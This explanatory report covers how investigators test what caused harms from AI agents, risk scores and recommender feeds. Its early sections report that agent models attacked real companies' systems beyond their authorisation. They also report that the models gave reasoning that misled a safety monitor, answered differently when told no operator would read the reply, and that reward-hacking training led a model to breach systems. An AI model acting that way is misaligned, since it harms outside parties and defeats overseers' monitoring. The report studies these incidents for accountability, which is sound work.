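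When Anthropic paused the recorded runs and questioned the models, the answers depended on the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm to real systems in 13 per cent of its ordinary answers, but in 27 per cent when the question promised that no operator would read the reply. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It answered yes 75 per cent of the time when asked whether it had authorisation, but when asked who exactly had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, it said every time that it had no permission. Neither answer shows what influenced the model during the attack.

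Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the PyPI run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be real. In the recorded run, the model clearly judged the result to be real in its reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the context had biased the model's reading of the evidence.

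That is probably right, but the two figures exaggerate the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, whereas in 27 per cent of cases the original reasoning did not address the matter. The original run also began with an instruction that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to doubt signs of a real connection.

An agent's written reasoning can mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic tested a monitor, a second model that checks transcripts for dangerous conduct, on the PyPI run. When the monitor could see the agent's reasoning, it flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

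### Rerunning a failure with one thing changed

A causal replay applies the but-for test to an agent. Investigators keep the recorded history up to a chosen step, alter one step or input, and rerun the agent from there many times. They then compare the failure rate with that of unaltered reruns.

Suppose the delivery-robot company uses an agent to buy supplies. It is asked for 50 batteries but orders 500. The transcript shows that at step 12 the agent wrote "50 packs" in its notes, and a pack holds ten. Investigators restart the agent just after that step, 20 times with the original note and 20 times with the note changed to "50 batteries". It orders too many in 14 of the runs with the original note and in five of the runs with the changed one.

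The failure rates are 0.70 and 0.25, but with only 20 runs in each group, chance could account for part of the 0.45 difference. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary if investigators repeated the test, is √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 20), or about 0.14. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.28, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73. The note almost certainly made the error more likely, but investigators cannot say whether its effect was modest or very large. Four times as many runs with the same failure rates would halve the margin and narrow the interval to about 0.31 to 0.59.

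The test does not show that the note caused the original mistake. The agent still ordered too many in a quarter of the runs with the corrected note, perhaps because the supplier's page was confusing. If correcting the note never causes an error, the original note accounts for about nine of the 14 failures, or 64 per cent. As with Ms Jones's diabetes, the comparison gives only a probability that the note caused this particular mistake.

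Investigators could correct the wrong note, delete it or have the agent write it again, and each change answers a different but-for question. Deleting the note shows whether the agent would have failed without it. Correcting it removes the error but also gives the agent a right answer that it might not have found by itself.

### What Anthropic's reruns found

Anthropic applied this method to three of its four incidents. The table gives the share of reruns in which the model went ahead with the conduct in question. Anthropic started the reruns at different points and followed them for different numbers of steps, so the two figures can be compared only within a row.

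| Model | Change to the transcript | Went ahead, unchanged | Went ahead, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the target was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted targets | 100% | 10% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record of a company several years old | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice in the system's output forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
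| Research model | Real company's name made fictitious | 94.5% | 100% |

The Opus 4.7 reruns distinguish between two explanations of the attack on the real company. The model might have failed to realise that the company was real, or it might have realised this and assumed that it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's behaviour, but evidence that access was forbidden changed it a lot. This supports the second explanation, which the model's written reasoning had already suggested by describing the site as real but treating it as part of the exercise. The reruns are stronger evidence than the reasoning alone.

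A prohibition can also stop an agent from acting regardless of why it would have acted, just as OpenAI's emergency change to ChatGPT's instructions could reduce flattery even if the original instructions hadn't caused it. The reruns establish that the missing prohibition passes the but-for test, but they are less direct evidence that the agent acted because it assumed it had permission.

The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. With signs that the system was real, the model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, yet it went ahead just as often. So its stated belief that it was in a simulation seems to have had little influence on what it did. But when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22 per cent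 of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. These results fit a model that goes ahead as long as it has some room to doubt that the target is real.

The reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects "momentum", in which a model continues a course of action because it has already begun. Alternatively, a reminder may have less effect when it is further back in the text, whatever comes in between. Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by filling the gap with unrelated text.

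The internal research model had broken into outsiders' systems after its practice target shut down, and it stopped when it recognised a real company's name. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Someone who had read only the original transcript would have overestimated the model's restraint.

Another rerun suggests that Anthropic's test setup contributed. When Anthropic added a permitted way to abandon a broken task, the research model used it every time, within four turns of discovering that its target had gone. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that both companies put much of the blame on operational mistakes and on tasks that were too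 difficult or impossible. The reruns support the explanation about impossible tasks, at least for the research model. No experiment is needed to show that the open internet connection also contributed, since an agent without internet access could not have reached anyone's systems.

### When a successful repair is mistaken for a cause

Several research groups have tried to automate this kind of test. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) gives each step of a failed run a "causal responsibility score". A language model writes three corrected versions of the step, and the program works out whether the run would succeed with each one. The step scores 1 if at least one version would lead to success, and 0 otherwise.

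Taking the best of three shows that the run could have been rescued at that step, but not that the step caused the failure. In the battery example, changing "500" to "50" at the checkout would prevent the mistake, so the checkout step would score 1, even though the agent had only copied a quantity that followed from its earlier note. The model that writes the corrections also receives information about how the run failed, which makes such late rescues easier.

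A score of 1 can also be due to luck. With the original note, the purchasing agent got the order right in six runs out of 20, or 30 per cent. If an edit made no difference, the chance of at least one success in three reruns would still be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. Comparing failure rates over many runs avoids this problem because the unaltered reruns show how often the agent succeeds without the edit.

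Bonagiri and colleagues repaired 555 of 1,299 failures across four sets of test problems. Of these repairs, 201 were on programming problems, where they could check the result by running code. For the other 354, on mathematics, web searches and medical questions, they had a model predict whether the corrected run would succeed instead of carrying it out.

Their method also changed the agent they were studying by requiring it to record its work as a series of labelled steps. On the mathematics problems, this reduced the agent's accuracy from 88.1 to 75.0 per cent, and the repairs then brought it back to 88.1. Some of the failures they explained probably came from the record-keeping. The score can still serve its main purposes, which are to fix failed runs and produce training examples, but an investigator needs stronger evidence before blaming a step.

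### Steps that cause a failure together

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) repeatedly reruns the agent and reports the uncertainty in each result. In his example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Shah argues that it would be a mistake to blame the step that issued the refund, because that step only carried out the earlier decision.

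Shah's program has the same model redo a step, without any correction, and then continue to the end. Redoing an early step also redoes every later one, so an irrelevant first step can seem important because the agent gets another chance at the decision that mattered. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a fresh attempt still measurably changes the outcome. This is the last point at which the agent could have avoided the failure, not where the trouble started, which in his example was the customer's message.

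Some failures have no single decisive step. Suppose a run fails only if steps A and B both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when the agent tries it again. In the recorded run, both went wrong. Repeating A and leaving B as recorded lowers the failure rate from 100 to 30 per cent, an effect of 0.70, and repeating only B does the same. Repeating both lowers the rate to 9 per cent, an effect of 0.91. The two separate effects add up to 1.40, so they cannot be shares of one failure.

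The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages each step's effect over the different orders in which investigators could repeat the steps. Repeating A first has an effect of 0.70, and repeating it after B has an effect of 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. The average is 0.455 for A and the same for B, for a total of 0.91. Shah's program gave close estimates, 0.44 and 0.45, in an artificial test where he knew the answer. He did not validate the program on real failures, where nobody knows the right division beforehand.

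### Can a model find the cause by reading the transcript?

Reruns are slow and expensive, so many researchers instead give the transcript to a language model and ask it what went wrong. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests this approach on failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. It defines the decisive step as the earliest one that, if corrected alone, would have made the run succeed. Bonagiri and colleagues note that the best method identified this step 14.2 per cent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure probably understates what current ones can do.

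Its successor, Who&When Pro (2026), obtains its answers by experiment. It replays a recorded run exactly up to a chosen point, inserts one error and lets the agent continue. This produced 12,326 labelled answers. Because each error was inserted at a known point, the labels do not depend on anyone's reading of a transcript. But an inserted error may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one, and a test with one error per run provides little evidence about failures in which several steps combine.

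In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce argued in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label based on a finished transcript, however carefully read, cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it.

In an analysis of ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks had delivered the harmful content in a response from an online service. This doesn't show that such responses are the weak point, because 84.6 per cent of all the tasks that could be classified delivered the content that way. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, or with a difference in either direction.

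Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that anyone who blames a failure on an agent's history should test the claim by restoring the agent's situation at the relevant moment, changing only the history it sees, and running the agent from there. They would also accept a less demanding method if researchers had checked it against experiments of this kind. Models that read transcripts could still help investigators choose what to test, for example by suggesting which three of 500 steps to rerun.

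### What a replay needs

A rerun is informative only if it starts from the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested reruns by saving 24 moments partway through automated tasks in which tools failed at random, then restoring the saved states. Nine of the 24 reruns went differently from the original when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and 20 of the 24 did when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

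Yet five copies restored from the same saved state always matched one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have wrongly concluded that the replay was exact. The saved state omitted the program's position in the random number sequence that decided which tools failed. Once the researchers restored that too, every run matched the original. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice, because the experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model and the final outcome of the tasks never changed.

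Randomness inside a hosted model is harder to reproduce. Shah explains that companies' servers give varying answers to the same prompt even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because of rounding and the way they group requests. He found that a model on a local computer could repeat a run exactly. Investigators of a commercial agent can therefore only compare how often an action occurs across repeated runs, and only while the company still offers the model. Testing a newer version shows only what that version would do.

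The outside world also changes. A website may have new pages, a password may no longer work, and a program the agent used may not have recorded its state. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask for information about an agent's tools as well as its activity logs and system documentation.

Some actions should not be repeated. To rerun the Philadelphia case faithfully, Anthropic would have to let the model send the police another false tip. Shah's method excludes real tools with lasting effects and uses imitations instead. In its longer reruns, Anthropic had a Claude model make up the replies from websites and programs, and the company acknowledges that these replies could not perfectly reproduce the original environment.

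Simulations are particularly hard to interpret when the explanation depends on what the agent believed was real. Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercises and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. The testing software was also set up to provoke misbehaviour. The ranking of the models is therefore more credible than the percentages.

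### From the action to the training

A perfect replay can show that a missing prohibition or an impossible task led an agent to act, but not why its model responds that way. Anthropic searched the training of its recent models for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Milder examples appeared in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes, often where a task had a flaw that the model could exploit, but they did not become more common as training went on. This counts against the simplest explanation, that training had steadily rewarded the habit.

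Anthropic suspects that models differ in their attempts to break out of a test environment because of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well by exploiting flaws in its training tasks. In its one relevant experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then tested it in a simplified simulation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That version carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

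This is evidence of general causation, meaning that training a model in ways that encourage reward hacking can make it willing to carry out such an attack. It does not explain what OpenAI's agents did, because they had different training, or the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that never attacked.

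## What can investigators show when they obtain the model itself?

Anthropic could experiment on training because it owned the models. Outside investigators have sometimes had nearly as much access to risk-scoring models. These models give each person a number, such as an estimated chance of fraud, which an organisation uses to decide whom to help, lend to or investigate. They are usually far smaller than language models. They also normally give the same score every time for the same inputs, so an investigator who has the model can change one input, score the person again and know that the change caused any difference in the score. To explain why the model learned to respond that way, the investigator also needs the training data and the target, which is the quantity the developer trained the model to predict.

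### A health-care score that predicted cost

US hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital. They had the insurance data used as the model's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was trained to predict, and the patients' later health and costs.

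The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses could not fully explain the gap.

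The model did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's total medical cost for the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 that year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients had costs $1,801 a year lower than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

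Obermeyer and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the target. They trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's patients and compared the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Target | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
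| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing only what the model was trained to predict nearly doubled the share of Black patients. This comparison tests whether the bias would have arisen but for the original choice of target. Nobody outside Uber could run such a test on the software that mislabelled the pedestrian in Tempe.

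The three models were the researchers' own, so the results did not prove that the commercial model would respond in the same way. Its manufacturer helped to test this. It first repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's data, inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new target included health and bias was measured by counting illnesses. Checking the new scores against blood pressure or blood sugar would have been a more independent test.

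Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They calculated this by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, using each patient's actual health that year. That information isn't available to any model in advance, and their own model trained on chronic conditions reached only 26.7 per cent.

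The experiments do not explain why Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients as causes, and cite a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care from Black doctors. That is evidence of general causation, but does not show how much each factor mattered at this hospital. They also note that predicting cost was standard in the industry, but offer no evidence from inside the company about why it chose to predict cost.

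### Changing one trait at a time in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking benefit rules. Each year the city picked about 1,000 of those with the highest scores for investigation, which could include a search of their homes. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, 2023) describes how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with WIRED, obtained the model file and its training code after nearly two years of requests. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included them in the code behind a set of charts.

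The model passed 315 inputs through 500 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions. A single tree is easy to follow, but with 500 it is hard to see how gender affects the score. Braun and colleagues therefore made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Counting the top 10 per cent of scores as high risk, they found that the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag people when they were listed as female as when they were listed as male.

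In the unaltered data, women's scores were on average only 0.01 higher than men's. Changing gender alone produced a gap of almost 0.02, so other differences between the men and women hid part of the effect. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data, but when Braun and colleagues gave everyone one child, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the original gap for parents came from inputs that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

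Language had a larger effect. People were 2.22 times as likely to be rated high risk when all the Dutch proficiency inputs were set to poor as when they were set to strong. Age had the largest effect, with younger people scoring higher.

These results are strong evidence about the model, because nothing else differed between the copies, but weaker evidence about real people. Some of the altered records describe unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child, and the model may score them oddly. Braun and colleagues reduced this problem by finding more than 130 rules linking one input to another and changing linked inputs together.

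A test that changes one trait can also miss discrimination. The computer scientist Matt Kusner and the statistician Joshua Loftus made this point in a 2020 article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. They write that an experimenter can easily change the name on a patient's file, but few aspects of something as complex as ethnicity are so easy to change. The health-care score is an extreme case because race was not an input. A test like Rotterdam's would have had nothing to change and would have found no effect of race.

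### Who was investigated, and why

The Rotterdam test could show that a particular woman would have scored lower if the city had recorded her as a man, but not that she would have escaped investigation. The city also chose people through random samples and themed inquiries, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. It retrained the model every year, and Lighthouse Reports had only the version from 2020 and 2021. To apply the but-for test to one person's investigation, the journalists would have needed her score, that year's cutoff and a record of how the city had selected her.

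The city also withheld the results of the past investigations used to train the model. Without them, Braun and colleagues could not check whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often. They also could not retrain the model to test their suspicions about why those groups scored higher. For example, the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample as large as the full training set would have included about 880. The model may have learned a false pattern about young people from so few examples. This explanation is plausible but untested, like Koopman's inference about the legs under the Cruise taxi.

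In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that the city could have identified the model's biases before using it by examining its categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. A list of inputs that included gender and about 20 measures of language should have raised concern. But the city could not have learned from the list alone that language mattered much more than gender, or that parenthood by itself mattered little.

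Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias that it could not remove.

### Amsterdam's attempt to remove the bias

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. Its 15 inputs did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) draws on better evidence than the Rotterdam inquiry, because the city also supplied results showing whether the model had flagged people correctly. Data-protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so it ran the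 journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The first version of the model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch applicants. Among the people it flagged, however, it was wrong about 33.3 per cent of the non-Dutch and 39.6 per cent of the Dutch. The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and against Dutch applicants by the second. The city chose to use the share of all applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

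It then retrained the model, giving past cases of people with non-Western nationalities less weight if they had deserved investigation and more weight if they had not. On the test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

This success does not show that the past cases caused the bias, because reweighting can offset a bias from any source. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model may have learned from caseworkers' prejudices. But when caseworkers chose whom to investigate, non-Dutch applicants appeared less likely than Dutch ones to face a needless investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this explanation.

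From June to August 2023, the city used the new version on real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. The city announced in November that it was shelving the project, and the Dutch government's Algorithm Register still listed Smart Check as out of use in September 2025.

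The extra investigations probably occurred because the cutoff was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases were labelled as deserving investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of recipients. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain because, between the two tests, the city had changed the model, the applicants were different, and the investigators' decisions now had real consequences. Scoring the same applications with both versions would isolate the effect of the reweighting.

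### Outcomes without the model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused to give journalists the code or inputs of a model that selected parents for benefit checks, but the agency's supervisory body disclosed the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* (2024) explains that the model had selected 5,082 of these cases and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random.

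The random cases provided evidence that was missing in Rotterdam, indicating that women made no more mistakes on their applications than men. Yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women, so a higher rate of mistakes cannot explain the gap. Without the inputs, nobody outside the agency could say what caused it. Sweden's data protection authority closed its case after the agency stopped using the model during the authority's inspection, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* (2025), so there was one less official reason to find the cause.

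The New York State Department of Financial Services had much more data when it investigated the Apple Card, which Apple launched with the bank Goldman Sachs in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) covers nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The department used regression, a statistical method that compares outcomes while adjusting for other differences, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no unlawful discrimination.

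The bank also explained its decision on each person who had complained to the department, citing factors such as credit score, debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage. This is good evidence against the suspicion that the bank had set lower limits for women because they were women, since a large, general difference in how it treated similar men and women would probably have shown up in so much data.

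The finding is consistent with an overall gap between women and men. Suppose a bank gives everyone with a long credit history a limit of $8,000 and everyone else $2,000. If two thirds of men but only one third of women have long histories, men's limits average $6,000 and women's $4,000. A regression that adjusts for credit history would correctly find that men and women with the same history get the same limit, even though women's limits are lower on average.

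The Department of Financial Services acknowledged that credit histories can reflect past discrimination. It did not publish the size of any remaining difference, the margin of error, the characteristics it adjusted for, or the average credit limits of women and men. Readers therefore cannot tell how small a gap the analysis could have detected. The department also did not describe any test, similar to Obermeyer's, in which the bank retrained its model on a different target to see who would gain.

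### Newer inquiries

Later inquiries have not always had such access. In August 2026 the IMA (2026), a British watchdog for the rights of European citizens, accepted that the Department for Work and Pensions had effective safeguards against bias in a model that checks claims for benefit advances. The IMA drew on the department's own fairness assessment and on assurances from other organisations. Outsiders can learn from such documents that an agency looks for bias, but they cannot use them to test what produces a score.

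In June 2025, ProPublica analysed code and instructions obtained from the US Department of Veterans Affairs for a tool that used a language model to pick out contracts the department could cancel. The code gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. It also recommended cancelling a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, after finding none of the contract's details.

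The code proves that the model never saw the later pages, but not that their absence caused a particular mistake, because the vague instructions or the old model could also have caused it. ProPublica relied on experts' reading of the code and did not report rerunning the tool with complete contracts or clearer definitions.

ProPublica reported in a companion story that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list. But the programmer said that others would vet the list before any final decision, and the department had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all. To show that the tool caused a cancellation, investigators would need the reviewers' records and evidence that the reviewers would otherwise have kept the contract.

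## Have inquiries shown that recommender systems harmed people?

A risk score can change someone's life through a single decision, such as whether to investigate them. A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the posts in a social media feed, makes thousands of small choices for the same person over months or years. Each choice has little effect on its own, and the person's reaction to it influences the next.

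Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it, share it or watch it to the end. The software multiplies each estimate by a weight the company chose, adds the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first. For example, a like might have a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Total |
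|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.30 |
| Angry political post | 5% | 4% | 0.45 |

A recommender system can rank a political post above a photo even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo. If the user then argues in the comments, the model raises its estimates for similar posts. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified in a case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that developers choose the system's goal and the system gets better at reaching it as data accumulate. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites his testimony, along with an internal Meta presentation from 2023 that described the ranking of teenagers' feeds as "especially driven by engagement terms".

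An investigator who suspects that a feed harmed someone has to separate the effects of the ranking from those of the user's own choices. People follow accounts and search for subjects, and someone who is already unhappy may look for sad posts and linger over them, which leads the model to show more. Separating these effects requires a record of every post the feed displayed and why, and inquiries have rarely had one.

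### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north London, took her own life in November 2017. The inquest did not end until 30 September 2022, almost five years later, partly because of the struggle to obtain her data. In August 2022, less than a month before the hearings started, Meta supplied more than 1,200 Instagram posts that she had engaged with, including some of the most distressing material, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), a statement from the family's lawyers.

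Malay Mail (2023) reported from the inquest that, in the six months before her death, she saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram, 2,100 of them about depression, self-harm or suicide. Those 2,100 posts are about 13 per cent of the total, or 11 to 12 a day. The figures count only posts she reacted to, so she must have seen more. They also don't show whether Instagram recommended a post, she searched for it, or it came from an account she followed.

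The companies' witnesses disagreed about whether the material was safe. Judson Hoffman of Pinterest, an image-sharing site Molly also used, admitted that it had not been safe at the time and apologised. Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, said most of the Instagram posts were safe and that people should be able to express themselves, but conceded that two of the posts shown to the inquest had broken Instagram's rules. The coroner's independent expert, Navin Venugopal, concluded that the material would have made Molly feel more hopeless.

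The coroner, Andrew Walker, recorded in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* that she had died by self-harm while depressed and suffering "the negative effects of on-line content". He found it likely that the material had affected her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

That phrase reflects the legal standard in England and Wales, where a coroner asks whether something probably made more than a minimal, negligible or trivial contribution to a death. The coroner does not have to find that the person would otherwise have lived, so Walker's conclusion does not satisfy the but-for test, and he did not claim that it did.

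His findings about algorithms are more limited than many summaries suggest. He wrote that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which Molly had not requested. He wrote that these periods, "if involving this content", were likely to have had a negative effect on her. That wording leaves open how much of the harmful material reached her this way. His finding on the cause of death concerns the material she viewed, regardless of how it reached her. The campaign group Clean Up the Internet goes further, writing that he found that content fed to her by recommender algorithms had contributed to her death.

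The family had one piece of evidence about recommendations that did not depend on the companies' records. Leigh Day reports that after Molly's death, the family kept receiving emails from social media companies promoting depressing content. Nobody was asking for those emails, so the systems were still selecting content based on inferences about her. But the emails cannot show what share of the posts in her feed had also been recommended without her asking for them.

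The effects of her illness are even harder to separate from those of the posts. STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'* quotes the coroner, Andrew Walker, as saying that her depression had become "a more serious depressive illness". The posts may have worsened the illness, the illness may have led her to the posts, and the ranking may have strengthened both effects. If the companies had kept her full feed, investigators could at least have compared it with what a chronological feed would have shown her. Walker recommended that the government consider requiring platforms to retain what children view.

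### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. The UN Human Rights Council had already appointed an independent fact-finding mission, which reported in 2018. The mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It judged the company's response "slow and ineffective".

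The mission wrote that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to real discrimination and violence "must be independently and thoroughly examined". It regretted that Facebook was unable to provide data on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar. Without that data, the mission could document what people had posted, but not how many people had seen each post or why. Later that year, after commissioning its own assessment, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

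It is well established that Facebook carried incitement. The posts were public, and in 2024 another UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, described a covert network of military-run pages that had spread hate speech during the violence. But the mission's main findings on Facebook do not address whether the platform's ranking gave such posts a larger audience.

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) claims that Facebook's recommender systems harmed people, relying partly on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. One document, from 2019, describes "compelling evidence" that recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech and misinformation flourished on Facebook. Another document concerns a video of Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim speeches, which got more than 70 per cent of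 its views from "chaining", in which Facebook suggested the video to people who had been watching something else.

The figure for the video is direct evidence that recommendation can spread this kind of content in Myanmar. But the document dates from 2020, three years after the worst of the violence. Facebook also changed its ranking in January 2018 to favour posts that prompted comments and other interactions, so findings about the later system may not hold for the one in use in 2017. Some people who saw the video through a suggestion might have come across it anyway. To measure amplification in 2017, investigators would need that year's view counts, broken down by how each post reached its viewers, and an estimate of how far the same posts would have spread in an unranked feed.

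Even proof of amplification would not show that the extra views led to violence. The army had its own chain of command, and hatred of the Rohingya was much older than Facebook. Evidence from Germany makes an effect plausible. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) found that anti-refugee posts predicted more attacks on refugees in places with more Facebook users, and that the link weakened during local internet or Facebook outages. This supports the claim that Facebook as a medium can cause violence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, and German hate crimes are weak evidence about a military campaign.

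### What happens when researchers change the feed?

Experiments can isolate the effect of ranking because researchers change the feed but not the user's friends or interests. Outside academics and Meta ran the largest one around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues randomly gave some users a chronological feed for three months and left others with the usual ranked one. The study covered 23,391 adults on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram.

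People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of uncivil content in their feeds fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. Their political attitudes, knowledge and hostility to the other party did not change detectably.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), by Chhandak Bagchi, Filippo Menczer and colleagues, later questioned how typical the ranked feed had been. Meta had introduced temporary emergency measures around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the paper found that misinformation's share of views fell by about a quarter while they were in force. Users with the ranked feed therefore saw less misinformation than usual, and the comparison may make Facebook's ordinary ranking look better at filtering misinformation than it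 was. The critique does less to weaken the finding on attitudes, although a ranked feed with more misinformation might have changed opinions that this one did not.

The experiment also changed only the participants' feeds. Politicians and publishers who write posts to rank well kept doing so, and their posts appeared in the chronological feeds too. An experiment designed this way cannot detect harm that ranking causes by changing what people post.

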